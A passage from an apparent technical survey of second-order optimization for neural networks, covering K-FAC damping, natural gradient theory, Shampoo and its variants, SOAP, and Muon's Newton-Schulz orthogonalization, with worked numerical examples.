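The natural gradient step minimizes a quadratic model of the loss, which is accurate only near the current parameters. In the "yes" model above, suppose half of the true labels are "yes", so the best θ is 0. If training starts at p = 0.99, where θ is 4.6, the gradient is 0.49 and the Fisher value is 0.0099. The full step is therefore 49.5, which takes θ to −44.9 and raises the loss from 2.3 to 22.

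Damping adds a positive number λ to every eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix, so the step becomes −(F + λI)⁻¹g. With λ = 0.1, the same model moves by 4.5 and ends at θ = 0.14, close to the minimum. Damping barely changes the step in directions with curvature far above λ, but in directions with curvature far below λ the method behaves like gradient descent with learning rate 1/λ. Too much damping therefore discards curvature information in flat directions, where it helps most.

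Adding λI to A ⊗ S would spoil the factorization, so Martens and Grosse damp each factor separately:

(A + π√λ I) ⊗ (S + (√λ/π) I)

Martens and Grosse choose π so that the damping added to each factor is proportional to that factor's average eigenvalue. To their surprise, this often worked better than exact damping. Every five steps, they adjust λ using the ratio of the actual decrease in the loss to the decrease the quadratic model predicted. If the ratio exceeds ¾, they multiply λ by about 0.77, and if it is below ¼, they divide λ by the same number.

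Finally, K-FAC rescales the whole step to minimize the quadratic model with the exact Fisher matrix of the current mini-batch. This takes a single matrix-vector product. On one test network, the step without rescaling lowered the loss only when the damping was very strong. Multiplying the gradient by ten leaves the rescaling factor unchanged, so rescaling doesn't normalize the step.

### Capping the change in the predictions

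Ba and colleagues replaced the learning rate schedule with a limit on how far each step may change the predictions. Let v = F⁻¹g, with K-FAC's estimate in place of F. They use the learning rate

η = min(η_max, √(c/(vᵀFv)))

Since vᵀFv = gᵀF⁻¹g, whenever the limit binds the step is

−√c · F⁻¹g/√(gᵀF⁻¹g)

This is the normalized steepest-descent step under the norm √(vᵀFv), and its predicted KL divergence is always c/2. In the two-output example, F⁻¹g is the identity and gᵀF⁻¹g is 10, so with c = 0.01 the step is 0.032 times the identity. If the errors are ten times larger, F⁻¹g is ten times larger and η is ten times smaller, so the step is the same.

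Grosse and Martens (2016), in *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers*, had already clipped K-FAC steps in this way, but their limit took effect only near the start of training. Ba and colleagues started with c = 0.01, multiplied it by 0.96 every half pass through the data, and found that η reached η_max only at the beginning. For the rest of the run, their K-FAC was a normalized method, like normalized SGD but with a different norm. This outperformed a simple exponential decay of the learning rate on ImageNet.

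On GoogLeNet, an image classifier, this version trained about 3.5 times as fast as SGD with standard batch normalization (which rescales activations inside the network) and 1.5 to 2 times as fast as SGD with an improved form of batch normalization. Each iteration took only 5 to 10 percent longer than an SGD iteration. K-FAC also made nearly the same progress per example as the batch size grew from 256 to 2,048, while SGD lost efficiency. Ba and colleagues did not run normalized SGD, so their results don't show how much of the speedup came from the norm and how much from fixing the step's length.

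### Convergence in very wide networks

The best convergence theory for natural gradient descent concerns networks so wide that they behave almost linearly during training. Let u be the vector of outputs on all training examples, y the targets, and J the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. For squared error the gradient is Jᵀ(u − y), and a step Δ changes the outputs by about JΔ. With exact gradients, one step of gradient descent gives

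u_new − y = (I − ηJJᵀ)(u − y)

As on the two-parameter quadratic loss, uneven curvature makes this slow. If the eigenvalues of JJᵀ range from 1 to 1,000 and η = 1/1,000, part of the error takes about 4,600 steps to fall a hundredfold. The Fisher matrix is JᵀJ. It is singular when there are more parameters than outputs, so one inverts it only on the directions that affect the outputs. The natural gradient step is then −ηJᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹(u − y), and

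u_new − y = (1 − η)(u − y)

All parts of the error now shrink at the same rate, and with η = ½, seven steps reduce the error more than a hundredfold. Normalizing the gradient cannot equalize the rates, as on the quadratic loss.

Guodong Zhang, Martens and Grosse proved in 2019 that this argument holds for sufficiently wide networks with one hidden layer, where J changes little during training. They also showed that K-FAC reaches a global minimum under the same assumptions. Ryo Karakida and Kazuki Osawa showed in 2020 that for deep networks of infinite width, natural gradient descent keeps its fast rate even when it ignores interactions between layers or uses K-FAC's factors.

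These theorems show a clear advantage for preconditioning over gradient descent, but they concern full-batch training on squared error, and they assume that J hardly changes, which means that the network learns almost no new features. Noise also reduces the advantage. Martens showed that SGD with a constant learning rate and parameters averaged over the run matches the asymptotic speed of natural gradient descent. Natural gradient descent can still make much faster progress from a poor starting point, which matters when the number of steps is limited.

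### Learning features from correlated inputs

Zhang, Moniri and colleagues (2025), in *On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and Provable Feature Learning*, studied networks whose hidden layer does change. In their simplest problem, the target is M*K*x plus noise, where K* is a wide matrix that reduces the input x to a few features. A network MKx must find those features, which means that the rows of K must span the same subspace as the rows of K*. With unlimited data, the gradient for K is

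Mᵀ(MK − M*K*)A

where A is again the second moment of the inputs. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, A is a multiple of the identity and does no harm. Otherwise it distorts the gradient, and SGD can become very slow even when A is only mildly uneven. The K-FAC factor for the outputs of this layer is S = MᵀM, and the update becomes

K_new = (1 − η)K + η(MᵀM)⁻¹MᵀM*K*

The last term lies entirely in the correct subspace, so the part of K outside that subspace shrinks by the factor 1 − η at every step, whatever A is. Zhang, Moniri and colleagues prove the corresponding result for finite batches, which gives the first rate for this problem that does not depend on a condition number. They also show that SGD fails to learn useful features in a nonlinear network with one hidden layer when the inputs are uneven, and that K-FAC's preconditioning greatly improves the features. Adam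 and batch normalization only mildly reduced the problem. Dividing the gradient by its length would not remove A either.

The proofs use Gaussian inputs, update the two layers in turn and draw a fresh batch for each update, so they are weak evidence about training a large model. In *Double Preconditioning (DoPr)*, Zhang, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by multiplying gradients by a K-FAC-style input factor before passing them to Adam or to Muon, an optimizer that balances the singular values of each layer's update. Robot controllers and language models trained this way did better at their tasks, but their validation loss did not consistently improve. Comparing optimizers by loss alone could miss this benefit.

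### Is K-FAC a curvature method?

In 2022 Frederik Benzing challenged the standard explanation that K-FAC works because it approximates natural gradient descent. In Benzing's controlled experiments, K-FAC performed significantly better than exact second-order updates. If the standard explanation were right, the exact updates should have done at least as well.

Benzing proposed that K-FAC instead approximates gradient descent on neurons. Suppose one wants to move each layer's outputs s, instead of its weights, against their gradient. For each example, the change in weights ΔW should satisfy ΔW a = −ηe. One matrix cannot do this for every example at once, so one chooses the least-squares solution, which is

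ΔW = −η E[eaᵀ] (E[aaᵀ])⁻¹ = −η G A⁻¹

Gradient descent on neurons gives K-FAC's update without S. It uses no curvature of the loss, since A depends only on the activations. Factored damping can push K-FAC toward the same update. When √λ/π is much larger than the eigenvalues of S, the damped S is nearly a multiple of the identity, so multiplying by its inverse mostly rescales the step. Benzing reported that gradient descent on neurons was often more efficient than K-FAC in both computation and data.

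Zhang, Moniri and colleagues confirmed the main finding on small models, where full second-order methods converged much more slowly than K-FAC and were less stable. Their theory attributes K-FAC's benefit largely to removing A, which does not require approximating the Fisher matrix. The infinite-width theory cannot explain the gap, because in that setting K-FAC and exact natural gradient descent train equally fast. Benzing's result does not settle whether exact curvature was unhelpful or the exact methods needed larger batches and better control of the step.

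### The full Gauss-Newton matrix on language models

Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, tested how much accurate curvature could help with very large batches. They trained transformer language models with 45 and 150 million parameters on web text. A Gauss-Newton matrix for the larger model would have more than 10¹⁶ entries, so they never formed it. At each step they replaced the network by its linear approximation and the loss by a quadratic one, and minimized the result with many small steps of Muon. The exact minimizer is the step −(Gauss-Newton matrix)⁻¹g. They then used a line search to set how far to move toward the solution, and training was unstable without it.

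The table gives the number of steps each method needed to bring the validation loss to 3.25. Each method used a batch so large that increasing it further would barely reduce this number, and all runs started from a model that AdamW had briefly trained. SOAP is a variant of Shampoo that runs Adam in rotated coordinates.

| Method | Batch size (tokens) | Steps to loss 3.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Full Gauss-Newton | 240 million | 54 |
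| Gauss-Newton, each layer separately | 120 million | 78 |
| SOAP | 240 million | 292 |
| Muon | 40 million | about 860 |

The layerwise version, which ignores interactions between layers as K-FAC does, needed only 1.4 times as many steps as the full method, so it keeps most of the potential gain. The remaining gap between it and SOAP leaves room for better approximations within each layer. Using the exact loss on the linearized network instead of its quadratic approximation made little difference.

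Gauss-Newton's advantage depended on the batch size. With a fixed total of 3 billion training tokens, Gauss-Newton and SOAP did about equally well up to batches of 4 million tokens, and Gauss-Newton did better only with larger batches. At 120 million tokens per batch, it reached a loss of 3.45 in 20 steps, while AdamW ended above 4.4. But AdamW reached 3.4 with batches of 1.2 million tokens and the same total. This agrees with the theory that using curvature speeds up the part of training that gradient noise does not limit.

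The 54 steps also involved a lot of sequential work. Each batch of 240 million tokens supplied roughly 1,800 Muon steps on the approximate loss, and the implementation ran about 1.5 times slower than standard training. Abreu and colleagues treat Muon on the true loss, with the same small batches, as an upper bound on what their method can achieve. The experiment therefore measures how much progress a step can make with accurate curvature, but a practical optimizer would still have to find such a step with little computation. The results show that exact curvature need not perform worse than the approximations to it, but they do not settle Benzing's challenge because the experiment did not test K-FAC.

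## Shampoo: AdaGrad for matrices

K-FAC builds its two factors from a layer's activations and error signals, so the software must know how each layer works. Gupta, Koren and Singer (2018), in *Shampoo*, built two factors from the gradient matrix alone. They wanted an affordable version of full-matrix AdaGrad, which flattens a layer's m × n gradient G into a vector g and multiplies it by A_t^(−1/2), where A_t is the sum of g gᵀ over all steps so far. A_t is as large as the layer's exact Fisher matrix, so Shampoo instead stores two matrices of the same sizes as K-FAC's factors:

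L_t = L_{t−1} + G_t G_tᵀ and R_t = R_{t−1} + G_tᵀ G_t

The entries of L are inner products between rows of the gradients, and the entries of R are inner products between columns. Both matrices start at a small multiple of the identity, and the update is

W_new = W − η L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4)

This is equivalent to multiplying the flattened gradient by the preconditioner D = L^(−1/4) ⊗ R^(−1/4). Most current versions use running averages instead of sums, as *Purifying Shampoo* (2025) notes, so they approximate a full-matrix version of Adam.

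### Where the exponent −1/4 comes from

The exponent follows from an upper bound on A_t. For symmetric matrices, X ⪯ Y means that Y − X has no negative eigenvalue. Suppose G has rank r, with singular values σ_i and singular vectors u_i and v_i. Then g is the sum of r vectors σ_i (u_i ⊗ v_i). The square of a sum of r numbers is at most r times the sum of their squares, so

g gᵀ ⪯ r Σ σ_i² (u_i u_iᵀ) ⊗ (v_i v_iᵀ)

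Replacing each v_i v_iᵀ by the identity only makes the right-hand side larger, and it becomes r (GGᵀ) ⊗ I. Replacing each u_i u_iᵀ gives r I ⊗ (GᵀG) in the same way. Adding over all steps shows that A_t lies below both r L ⊗ I and r I ⊗ R. These two matrices commute, and a theorem on matrix means says that A_t then lies below their geometric mean:

A_t ⪯ r L^(1/2) ⊗ R^(1/2)

AdaGrad divides by the square root of A_t. Taking square roots preserves the order ⪯, so A_t^(1/2) ⪯ √r L^(1/4) ⊗ R^(1/4). Shampoo divides by L^(1/4) ⊗ R^(1/4), without the factor √r.

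After a single step with G = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], the matrix A has one nonzero eigenvalue, 10, and AdaGrad has no information about the other three directions. The eigenvalues of L^(1/2) ⊗ R^(1/2) are 9, 3, 3 and 1, all nonzero. This matters because a preconditioner scales the gradient most along the directions with the smallest eigenvalues.

### The regret bound

Let H = L^(1/4) ⊗ R^(1/4), and let B_F be the largest Frobenius distance between the best weights and any weights the algorithm visits. As in the AdaGrad proof, the regret is at most

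B_F² Tr(H)/(2η) + (η/2) Σ gᵀH⁻¹g

where Tr is the trace and each term of the sum uses the H of its own step. The first term has this simple form because H never shrinks in any direction. The matrix inequality bounds the sum by 2r Tr(H). With η = B_F/√(2r), Gupta and colleagues obtain

regret ≤ √(2r) B_F Tr(L^(1/4)) Tr(R^(1/4))

If the gradients are bounded, each trace grows at most like T^(1/4), so the regret grows like √T, the best possible rate. The theorem does not cover the running averages or momentum that practitioners add.

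### When less structure gives a worse bound

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Preconditioners in Adaptive Optimization*, and, independently, An, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ASGO*, analyzed a simpler method that drops R:

W_new = W − η (Σ GGᵀ)^(−1/2) G

Its regret is at most a constant times B_S Tr((Σ GGᵀ)^(1/2)), where B_S measures the same distance as B_F but in the spectral norm. Xie and colleagues proved that, up to constants, this bound is never larger than Shampoo's, even though the method uses less memory and computation. They also proved a single bound that covers a family of methods, which explains why a fuller preconditioner can do worse.

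Each method divides the gradient by a matrix H, scaled here to have trace 1, from a particular set: multiples of the identity for AdaGrad-Norm, all positive definite matrices for full-matrix AdaGrad, and matrices that treat every column alike for one-sided Shampoo. The regret bound is the product of a gradient term and a distance term. The gradient term is the smallest value of √(Σ gᵀH⁻¹g) over the set. The distance term is the largest value of √(xᵀHx) over the set, where x is the difference from the best weights, written as a vector. Enlarging the set lowers the gradient term and raises the distance term.

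In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, every gradient of a square layer is a permutation matrix, and the entries take turns being 1. Suppose the layer is 10 × 10, there are 100 rounds, and the difference from the best weights is a matrix whose ten singular values all equal 1.

| Method | Distance term | Gradient term | Bound, constants dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shampoo, Gupta and colleagues' bound | 3.16 | 3,162 | 10,000 |
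| Full-matrix AdaGrad | 3.16 | 100 | 316 |
| One-sided Shampoo | 0.316 | 316 | 100 |
| AdaGrad-Norm | 0.316 | 316 | 100 |

One-sided Shampoo's bound is a hundred times smaller than the original Shampoo bound, but no smaller than that of AdaGrad-Norm, which uses a single learning rate. One-sided Shampoo has the smaller bound when the gradients share a few left singular vectors. If every gradient has the same length as before but is rank one, always with the same left singular vector, one-sided Shampoo's bound falls to 32 while AdaGrad-Norm's stays at 100. An and colleagues argue that this case is typical in deep learning, since researchers have often found that gradients are close to low rank while the total change in the weights during pretraining has high rank. One-sided Shampoo's advantage here is the matrix version of AdaGrad's advantage when gradients are sparse and the solution is dense,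 with singular values in place of coordinates.

Xie and colleagues also compared convergence on quadratic losses with the same curvature for every column of the weights. For a 10 × 10 layer, the worst-case guarantees after T steps are 1/T for one-sided Shampoo, 10/T for AdaGrad-Norm, and 100/T for both diagonal and full-matrix AdaGrad. This class of problems favors one-sided Shampoo because the solution is bounded only in the spectral norm. On a linear regression of this type with a million parameters, one-sided Shampoo did best over 100 steps and full-matrix AdaGrad did worst, with the learning rate tuned for each method.

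This unified proof does not cover two-sided preconditioners. Like the proof that fails for Adam, it requires that the denominators never shrink as gradients accumulate. The sum of two Kronecker products is generally not a Kronecker product, and Xie and colleagues found a case in which the best Kronecker-factored H shrinks in one direction when gradients arrive in another. Shampoo's L and R only grow, so its regret bound still holds, but they are not the best choice in the sense that the unified proof requires.

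Kovalev's single proof for AdaGrad-type methods recovers the rates for one-sided Shampoo and gives the first guarantee for DASGO, a variant by An and colleagues that reduces computation by keeping only one learning rate per row. Kovalev's momentum speedup applies to DASGO but not in general to one-sided Shampoo, because the proof needs the smoothness matrix to commute with every preconditioner the method could use. For one-sided Shampoo, this holds only if the curvature is the same in every direction.

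All these results assume convex losses. On language models, Eschenhagen and colleagues found that neither one-sided version matched the two-sided method.

### With the memory switched off

If L and R contain only the current gradient G = USVᵀ, then L = US²Uᵀ and R = VS²Vᵀ. The update direction becomes

L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4) = (US^(−1/2)Uᵀ)(USVᵀ)(VS^(−1/2)Vᵀ) = UVᵀ

Every nonzero singular value becomes 1. UVᵀ is the polar factor of G, also called its matrix sign. Muon uses the polar factor of its momentum as its update. One-sided Shampoo gives the same result as the two-sided version, since its exponent of −1/2 removes all of S from one side.

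The polar factor is also the normalized steepest-descent step under the spectral norm. If no singular value of a step T exceeds 1, then ⟨G, T⟩ = Σ σ_i u_iᵀTv_i is at most Σ σ_i, with equality at T = UVᵀ. The example matrix G is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, so U equals V and the step is the identity, whose inner product with G is 4, the nuclear norm of G. Unlike the sign step and the Frobenius-normalized step, the polar factor moves equally far along (1, 1) and (1, −1). It also doesn't depend on the choice of axes.

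Shampoo with exponents of −1/4 passes the scale test at any memory length, apart from the small starting constant. If all the gradients grow tenfold, L and R grow a hundredfold, so the two roots together divide the gradient by an extra factor of 100^(1/4) × 100^(1/4) = 10.

### One quarter or one half

Many implementations use exponents of −1/2 on both sides. With the memory off, the update for G is then US⁻¹Vᵀ, which has singular values 1/3 and 1, so the step is longest in the direction where the gradient is weakest. The update also fails the scale test, because a gradient ten times larger gives an update ten times smaller.

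The case for this exponent comes from Morwani, Shapira and colleagues (2024), in *A New Perspective on Shampoo's Preconditioner*. They looked for the Kronecker product closest to the second moment E[g gᵀ] in the Frobenius norm. Rearranging the entries of an mn × mn matrix into an m² × n² one turns every Kronecker product into a rank-one matrix, so the best approximation comes from the largest singular value of the rearranged matrix. Power iteration finds it by repeating

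L ← E[G R Gᵀ], R ← E[Gᵀ L G]

Starting from identity matrices, one round gives Shampoo's factors, L = E[GGᵀ] and R = E[GᵀG]. The natural approximation to the second moment is therefore L ⊗ R, rather than the L^(1/2) ⊗ R^(1/2) of the upper bound. AdaGrad's inverse square root then gives each factor an exponent of −1/2. If the second moment is exactly a Kronecker product, it equals L ⊗ R divided by the trace of L. Dividing by the trace also makes the approximation pass the scale test, since the trace grows a hundredfold when the gradients grow tenfold.

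Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two matrices are proportional, measures the quality of the approximation. For a single step with G, the similarity to g gᵀ is 0.82 for L^(1/2) ⊗ R^(1/2), 0.89 for L ⊗ R, and 0.90 for the best Kronecker product. Morwani and colleagues found the same ranking on real networks. L ⊗ R was usually close to the best product, though the gap was larger on vision transformers.

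A closer fit does not guarantee a better optimizer. In the single-step example, the best Kronecker product has rank one, so it has no inverse. The Frobenius error depends mostly on the large eigenvalues, but the preconditioner depends most on the small ones. Morwani and colleagues don't claim a speedup, because practitioners already tune the exponent.

### Grafting

Grafting takes the direction of each layer's step from Shampoo and its length from another optimizer, usually Adam:

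step = ‖Adam's step‖_F × (Shampoo's step)/‖Shampoo's step‖_F

With the memory off, Adam's step for G has a Frobenius norm of 2. The Shampoo step with exponents of −1/2 has a norm of 1.05, and grafting rescales it to Adam's norm, which gives singular values of 0.63 and 1.90. The layer's step length then no longer depends on Shampoo's exponents or the size of its factors, and the update passes the scale test because Adam does, but grafting does not change the imbalance between directions.

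Eschenhagen and colleagues describe grafting as a way to compensate for badly scaled eigenvalues and outdated factors. Grafting also makes Shampoo resemble layerwise normalized SGD, with a preconditioned direction and a step length set by another optimizer. The regret bound no longer applies once grafting is used, because its proof relies on the step length that L and R determine.

### KL-Shampoo couples the factors

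Wu Lin and colleagues derived KL-Shampoo in 2025 by choosing the factors differently. They treat E[g gᵀ] and the Kronecker product as the covariances of two Gaussian distributions centered at zero, and they minimize the KL divergence between them. Up to constant factors, the solution satisfies

L = E[G R⁻¹ Gᵀ], R = E[Gᵀ L⁻¹ G]

Each factor is now computed from gradients that the other has rescaled. The algorithm keeps running averages of the two expressions, using the previous step's inverses to compute them.

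If the same gradient G arrives at every step and the two factors start as the same multiple of the identity, they settle at L = USUᵀ and R = VSVᵀ. For the example matrix their eigenvalues are 3 and 1, where Shampoo's are 9 and 1. The exponent −1/2 then gives

L^(−1/2) G R^(−1/2) = UVᵀ

KL-Shampoo therefore keeps the exponent that the approximation argument supports and still reduces to the polar factor, as Eschenhagen and colleagues proved. They suggest that ordinary Shampoo may work better with −1/2 than with −1/4 because −1/2 brings it closer to KL-Shampoo, but they haven't tested this explanation.

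### Shampoo and curvature

Shampoo's factors estimate the second moment C. If the labels came from the model instead of the data, L ⊗ R would approximate the Gauss-Newton matrix. Morwani and colleagues found that true labels worked nearly as well when each gradient came from a single example. Shampoo, however, uses the average gradient G_b of a batch of b examples, and

E[G_b G_bᵀ] = (1/b) E[GGᵀ] + (1 − 1/b) E[G]E[G]ᵀ

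At b = 256, the average over single examples has a weight of 1/256, and the mean gradient multiplied by itself has the remaining weight. The approximation to the Gauss-Newton matrix became visibly worse at that batch size.

Artemev, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting weight-space symmetries for approximating curvature*, connect Shampoo to the Hessian in another way. Reordering the hidden neurons of a network leaves its loss unchanged, so one gradient also reveals the gradients at all the reordered weights. Near a stationary point of a quadratic loss, the gradient is the Hessian H times the displacement w. Averaging over the reorderings gives

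average of g gᵀ ≈ H (average of w wᵀ) H

If the average of w wᵀ is proportional to the identity, the Hessian is proportional to the square root of the averaged second moment, which would explain why Shampoo takes a square root. One choice of symmetries gives the same structure as Shampoo and Muon. The argument assumes that the same quadratic describes the loss at all the reordered weights, which may lie far apart.

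### Muon's update with two corrections

Eschenhagen and colleagues split Shampoo's update in the way that others had split Adam's into a sign and a length. Let M = USVᵀ be the momentum and p the exponent. Then

L^(−p) M R^(−p) = [L^(−p)(MMᵀ)^(1/4)] × UVᵀ × [(MᵀM)^(1/4)R^(−p)]

The middle factor is Muon's update, and the outer ones are the left and right adaptation matrices. Suppose that p = 1/4, the momentum has settled at the example matrix G, and mini-batch noise adds 9 to every eigenvalue of L and R. The eigenvalues of both factors are then 18 and 10. Each adaptation matrix multiplies the strong direction by (9/18)^(1/4) = 0.84 and the weak one by (1/10)^(1/4) = 0.56, so the final singular values are 0.71 and 0.32. In general, noise of size s shrinks a singular value from 1 to

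1/√(1 + s/σ²)

This is Adam's damping factor, applied to singular values. The ratio of the two singular values is 2.2, between Muon's 1 and normalized SGD's 3. As the noise grows, the ratio rises toward 3, so Shampoo balances the directions less.

As with Adam, correcting for noise does not explain the square root. Eschenhagen and colleagues derived the matrix that, applied to a noisy gradient, comes closest on average to the true polar factor. In this example, the average result has singular values of 0.5 and 0.1, the squares of those Shampoo gives. Noise correction also cannot explain why Shampoo converged faster than steepest descent under the spectral norm in their small full-batch test, where the gradients had no noise.

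They propose instead that Shampoo relaxes Muon's constraint. For a square layer, Muon's update Z is orthogonal at every step, so ZZᵀ and ZᵀZ both equal the identity. An update that is orthogonal on average over time must satisfy only

running average of E[ZZᵀ] = I and running average of E[ZᵀZ] = I

Requiring this of Z = AGB, with A and B fixed, gives KL-Shampoo's coupled equations, with A = L^(−1/2) and B = R^(−1/2). For a single parameter, the condition is that the mean squared step equals 1. In the earlier example with gradients of +10 and −1, the root of the second moment is 4.56, so the steps are 2.19 and −0.22. Their average is +0.26, which has the right sign, unlike the average of the signs, −0.6. The ideal solution of the coupled equations meets the condition, but the actual algorithm only approaches that solution.

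### SOAP: Adam in rotated coordinates

SOAP, which Nikhil Vyas and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses L and R only to choose coordinates. Let Q_L and Q_R contain the eigenvectors of L and R. As Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, summarize it, the update direction is

Q_L × Adam(Q_Lᵀ M Q_R) × Q_Rᵀ

SOAP rotates the momentum into the eigenvectors' coordinates, divides each entry by the square root of its second moment, and rotates the result back. If the eigenvectors are the original axes, SOAP is Adam. For G, the eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1) scaled to length one, and the rotated gradient is diagonal with entries 3 and 1. With the memory off, Adam turns this diagonal matrix into the identity, and rotating back leaves it unchanged. SOAP thus reaches the polar factor with Adam's ordinary square root, and it removes Adam's dependence on the choice of axes.

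Shampoo also divides each entry of the rotated gradient by a number, but that number is a product of one row value and one column value. For example, if the gradient is always G, Shampoo divides the off-diagonal entries by √3, although the gradient there is always zero. SOAP measures all mn second moments separately, which takes more memory. For a 1,000 × 1,000 layer, SOAP stores about six million numbers (two factors, two sets of eigenvectors, the momentum and the second moments), while Adam stores two million.

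### Stale preconditioners

The time needed to compute roots or eigenvectors grows with the cube of a layer's width, so implementations usually reuse old ones. Gupta and colleagues recomputed the roots only every 20 to 100 steps and saw almost no loss of accuracy. For dimensions above about 1,200, they used a diagonal factor. Their implementation ran nearly as many steps per second as Adam on image classifiers and about 30 percent fewer on a language model.

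An old preconditioner can badly unbalance the step when the gradient changes. Suppose the stored roots come from a gradient with singular values 3 and 1, and the new gradient has singular values 1 and 3 in the same two directions. If Shampoo computed its factors from the new gradient alone, both singular values of its step would be 1. With the stored roots, they are 1/3 and 3. Grafting would correct the length of this step but not the ninefold ratio between its singular values.

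Khona and colleagues found that this kind of lag made SOAP's loss spike when they trained language models with very large batches. They recomputed the eigenvectors at every step from statistics that included the current gradient, and replaced Shampoo's factors with KL-Shampoo's. The spikes disappeared, and training stayed stable with batches of up to 100 million tokens.

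## Muon: normalizing the singular values

Shampoo without its memory replaces the gradient with its polar factor. Muon takes this step directly and applies it to the momentum, so it stores no preconditioner. For a layer with weights W and momentum M = USVᵀ, the update is

M_new = βM + G, W_new = W − η UVᵀ

where UVᵀ comes from the new momentum. Every nonzero singular value of the step equals η, however large or small the gradients are. Muon is therefore a normalized momentum method, like normalized SGD with the spectral norm in place of the Euclidean one, and it passes the scale test. Bernstein (2025), in *Modular Manifolds*, likewise describes Muon as spectrally normalizing the updates. If a weight matrix has only one column, it has only one singular value, and Muon is exactly normalized SGD.

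### From spectral descent to Muon

The idea is about ten years older than Muon. Carlson, Cevher and Carin (2015), in *Stochastic Spectral Descent for Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, trained a two-layer probabilistic model with M visible and J hidden units. They proved that a step Δ in its weight matrix changes the loss by at most

⟨G, Δ⟩ + (MJ/2)‖Δ‖²

where G is the exact gradient and the norm is the spectral norm. This is the trade between gain and size that defines steepest descent, with sharpness λ = MJ, so the best step is −(‖G‖†/(MJ)) UVᵀ, where ‖G‖† is the nuclear norm. The step grows tenfold when the gradient does, unlike Muon's.

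Carlson and colleagues computed U and V with a full singular value decomposition at every step. This was practical because estimating each gradient already took 25 rounds of random sampling. On simulated data, their method reached its final likelihood in about a tenth as many iterations as SGD. They gave no convergence proof for noisy gradients and used a much larger step than the bound suggests. *Preconditioned Spectral Descent for Deep Learning*, published the same year by Carlson, Collins and colleagues, combined the spectral step with preconditioning.

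In 2022, Mark Tuddenham and colleagues added momentum by orthogonalizing each gradient and then averaging the results. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues released in 2024, averages the gradients first and then orthogonalizes the average, using a few matrix multiplications instead of a singular value decomposition. Jordan reports in the method's code repository, *Muon optimizer*, that Muon is over 30 percent more sample-efficient than AdamW, so it needs about 23 percent less data to make the same progress, and that it adds less than 3 percent to the running time.

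### The Newton-Schulz iteration

Muon approximates the polar factor by applying a polynomial to the momentum several times. In the classical Newton-Schulz iteration, one first divides M by its Frobenius norm, which brings every singular value between 0 and 1, and then repeats

X_new = (3X − XXᵀX)/2

Since XXᵀX = US³Vᵀ, each round leaves U and V unchanged and maps every singular value x to (3x − x³)/2. Repeating this moves any starting value between 0 and 1 toward 1. Jordan's version uses a different polynomial, 3.4445x − 4.775x³ + 2.0315x⁵, and stops after five rounds. The example matrix G = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] has singular values 3 and 1, which become 0.949 and 0.316 after dividing by √10.

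| Round | Classical, larger value | Classical, smaller value | Jordan's, larger value | Jordan's, smaller value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.949 | 0.316 | 0.949 | 0.316 |
| 1 | 0.996 | 0.459 | 0.752 | 0.945 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.640 | 1.048 | 0.757 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.829 | 0.682 | 1.041 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.958 | 1.134 | 0.682 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.753 | 1.134 |

Jordan's polynomial doesn't make the singular values converge to 1, and in this example the direction that started with the smaller value ends with the larger one. But it grows very small singular values faster, multiplying them by about 3.4 per round instead of the classical polynomial's 1.5. A value that starts at 0.001 reaches 0.47 after five rounds, compared with 0.008 for the classical polynomial.

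*MuonEq* (Chang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that five rounds of Muon's Newton–Schulz iteration multiply a singular value by at most 3.4445⁵, or about 485. A singular value that starts at a ten-thousandth of the momentum's Frobenius norm therefore ends below 0.05. In practice, Muon equalizes the singular values only within a certain range, and the smallest ones stay small.

Training seems to tolerate inaccurate orthogonalization. In *Polar Switch*, Du and Su (2026) calculate that Jordan's method, after a final rescaling, maps singular values between 0.001 and 1 to between 0.56 and 1.44. Their own polynomials narrow the range to between 0.90 and 1.08 with less computation. In three language-model pretraining setups, the final validation losses were nevertheless similar to those of established methods. On models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters, Chang and colleagues improved on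 Muon by rescaling the rows of the momentum before orthogonalizing it. Rescaling the rows also changes the polar factor, so the improvement may not come from more accurate orthogonalization.

### Scaling the step for each layer

The polar factor of an m × n matrix has min(m, n) singular values equal to 1, so its root-mean-square entry is 1/√max(m, n). Larger layers therefore receive smaller changes per weight, and implementations multiply the step by a factor that depends on the layer's shape. PyTorch offers three choices for this factor, and the table gives their values for two layers.

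| Rule | Factor | 4,096 × 1,024 layer | 1,024 × 4,096 layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's original | √max(1, m/n) | 2 | 1 |
| Bernstein's | √(m/n) | 2 | 0.5 |
| Matching AdamW | 0.2 √max(m, n) | 12.8 | 12.8 |

The last rule comes from the company Moonshot and gives every layer a root-mean-square change of 0.2η per weight, close to AdamW's. According to PyTorch's documentation, this rule lets users keep the learning rate and weight decay they tuned for AdamW. The rules differ in how fast each layer changes relative to the others, which orthogonalization alone does not determine.

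### Use in large language models

Du and Su list Kimi K3, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next among the open-weight models trained with Muon. Jordan recommends AdamW rather than Muon for embeddings, output layers and any parameter that is not a matrix.

DeepSeek (2026) used a similar division for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model with 552 billion parameters in its main network. Muon trained the weight matrices of the linear layers, and AdamW trained the normalization weights and biases. For the embedding tables and the output layer, DeepSeek rescaled the rows and columns of the momentum until each had about the same root-mean-square size. They report that this worked better than Adam and used less memory.

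The developers also split the query and key matrices of the attention layers by attention head and orthogonalized each piece separately, as did those of Kimi K3 and GLM-5. DeepSeek's explanation treats Muon as a preconditioned method. If M has full row rank, then

UVᵀ = (MMᵀ)^(−1/2) M

so the preconditioner is (MMᵀ)^(−1/2), and splitting the matrix gives each head its own. In DeepSeek's experiments, the split version outperformed the ordinary one. But normalized SGD also fits the preconditioned template, so the formula alone does not show that Muon adapts to anything beyond the size of the momentum.

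### Three normalized steps compared

Comparing the three normalized steps for G shows what Muon changes. The last column is the first-order decrease in the loss divided by the step's Frobenius norm.
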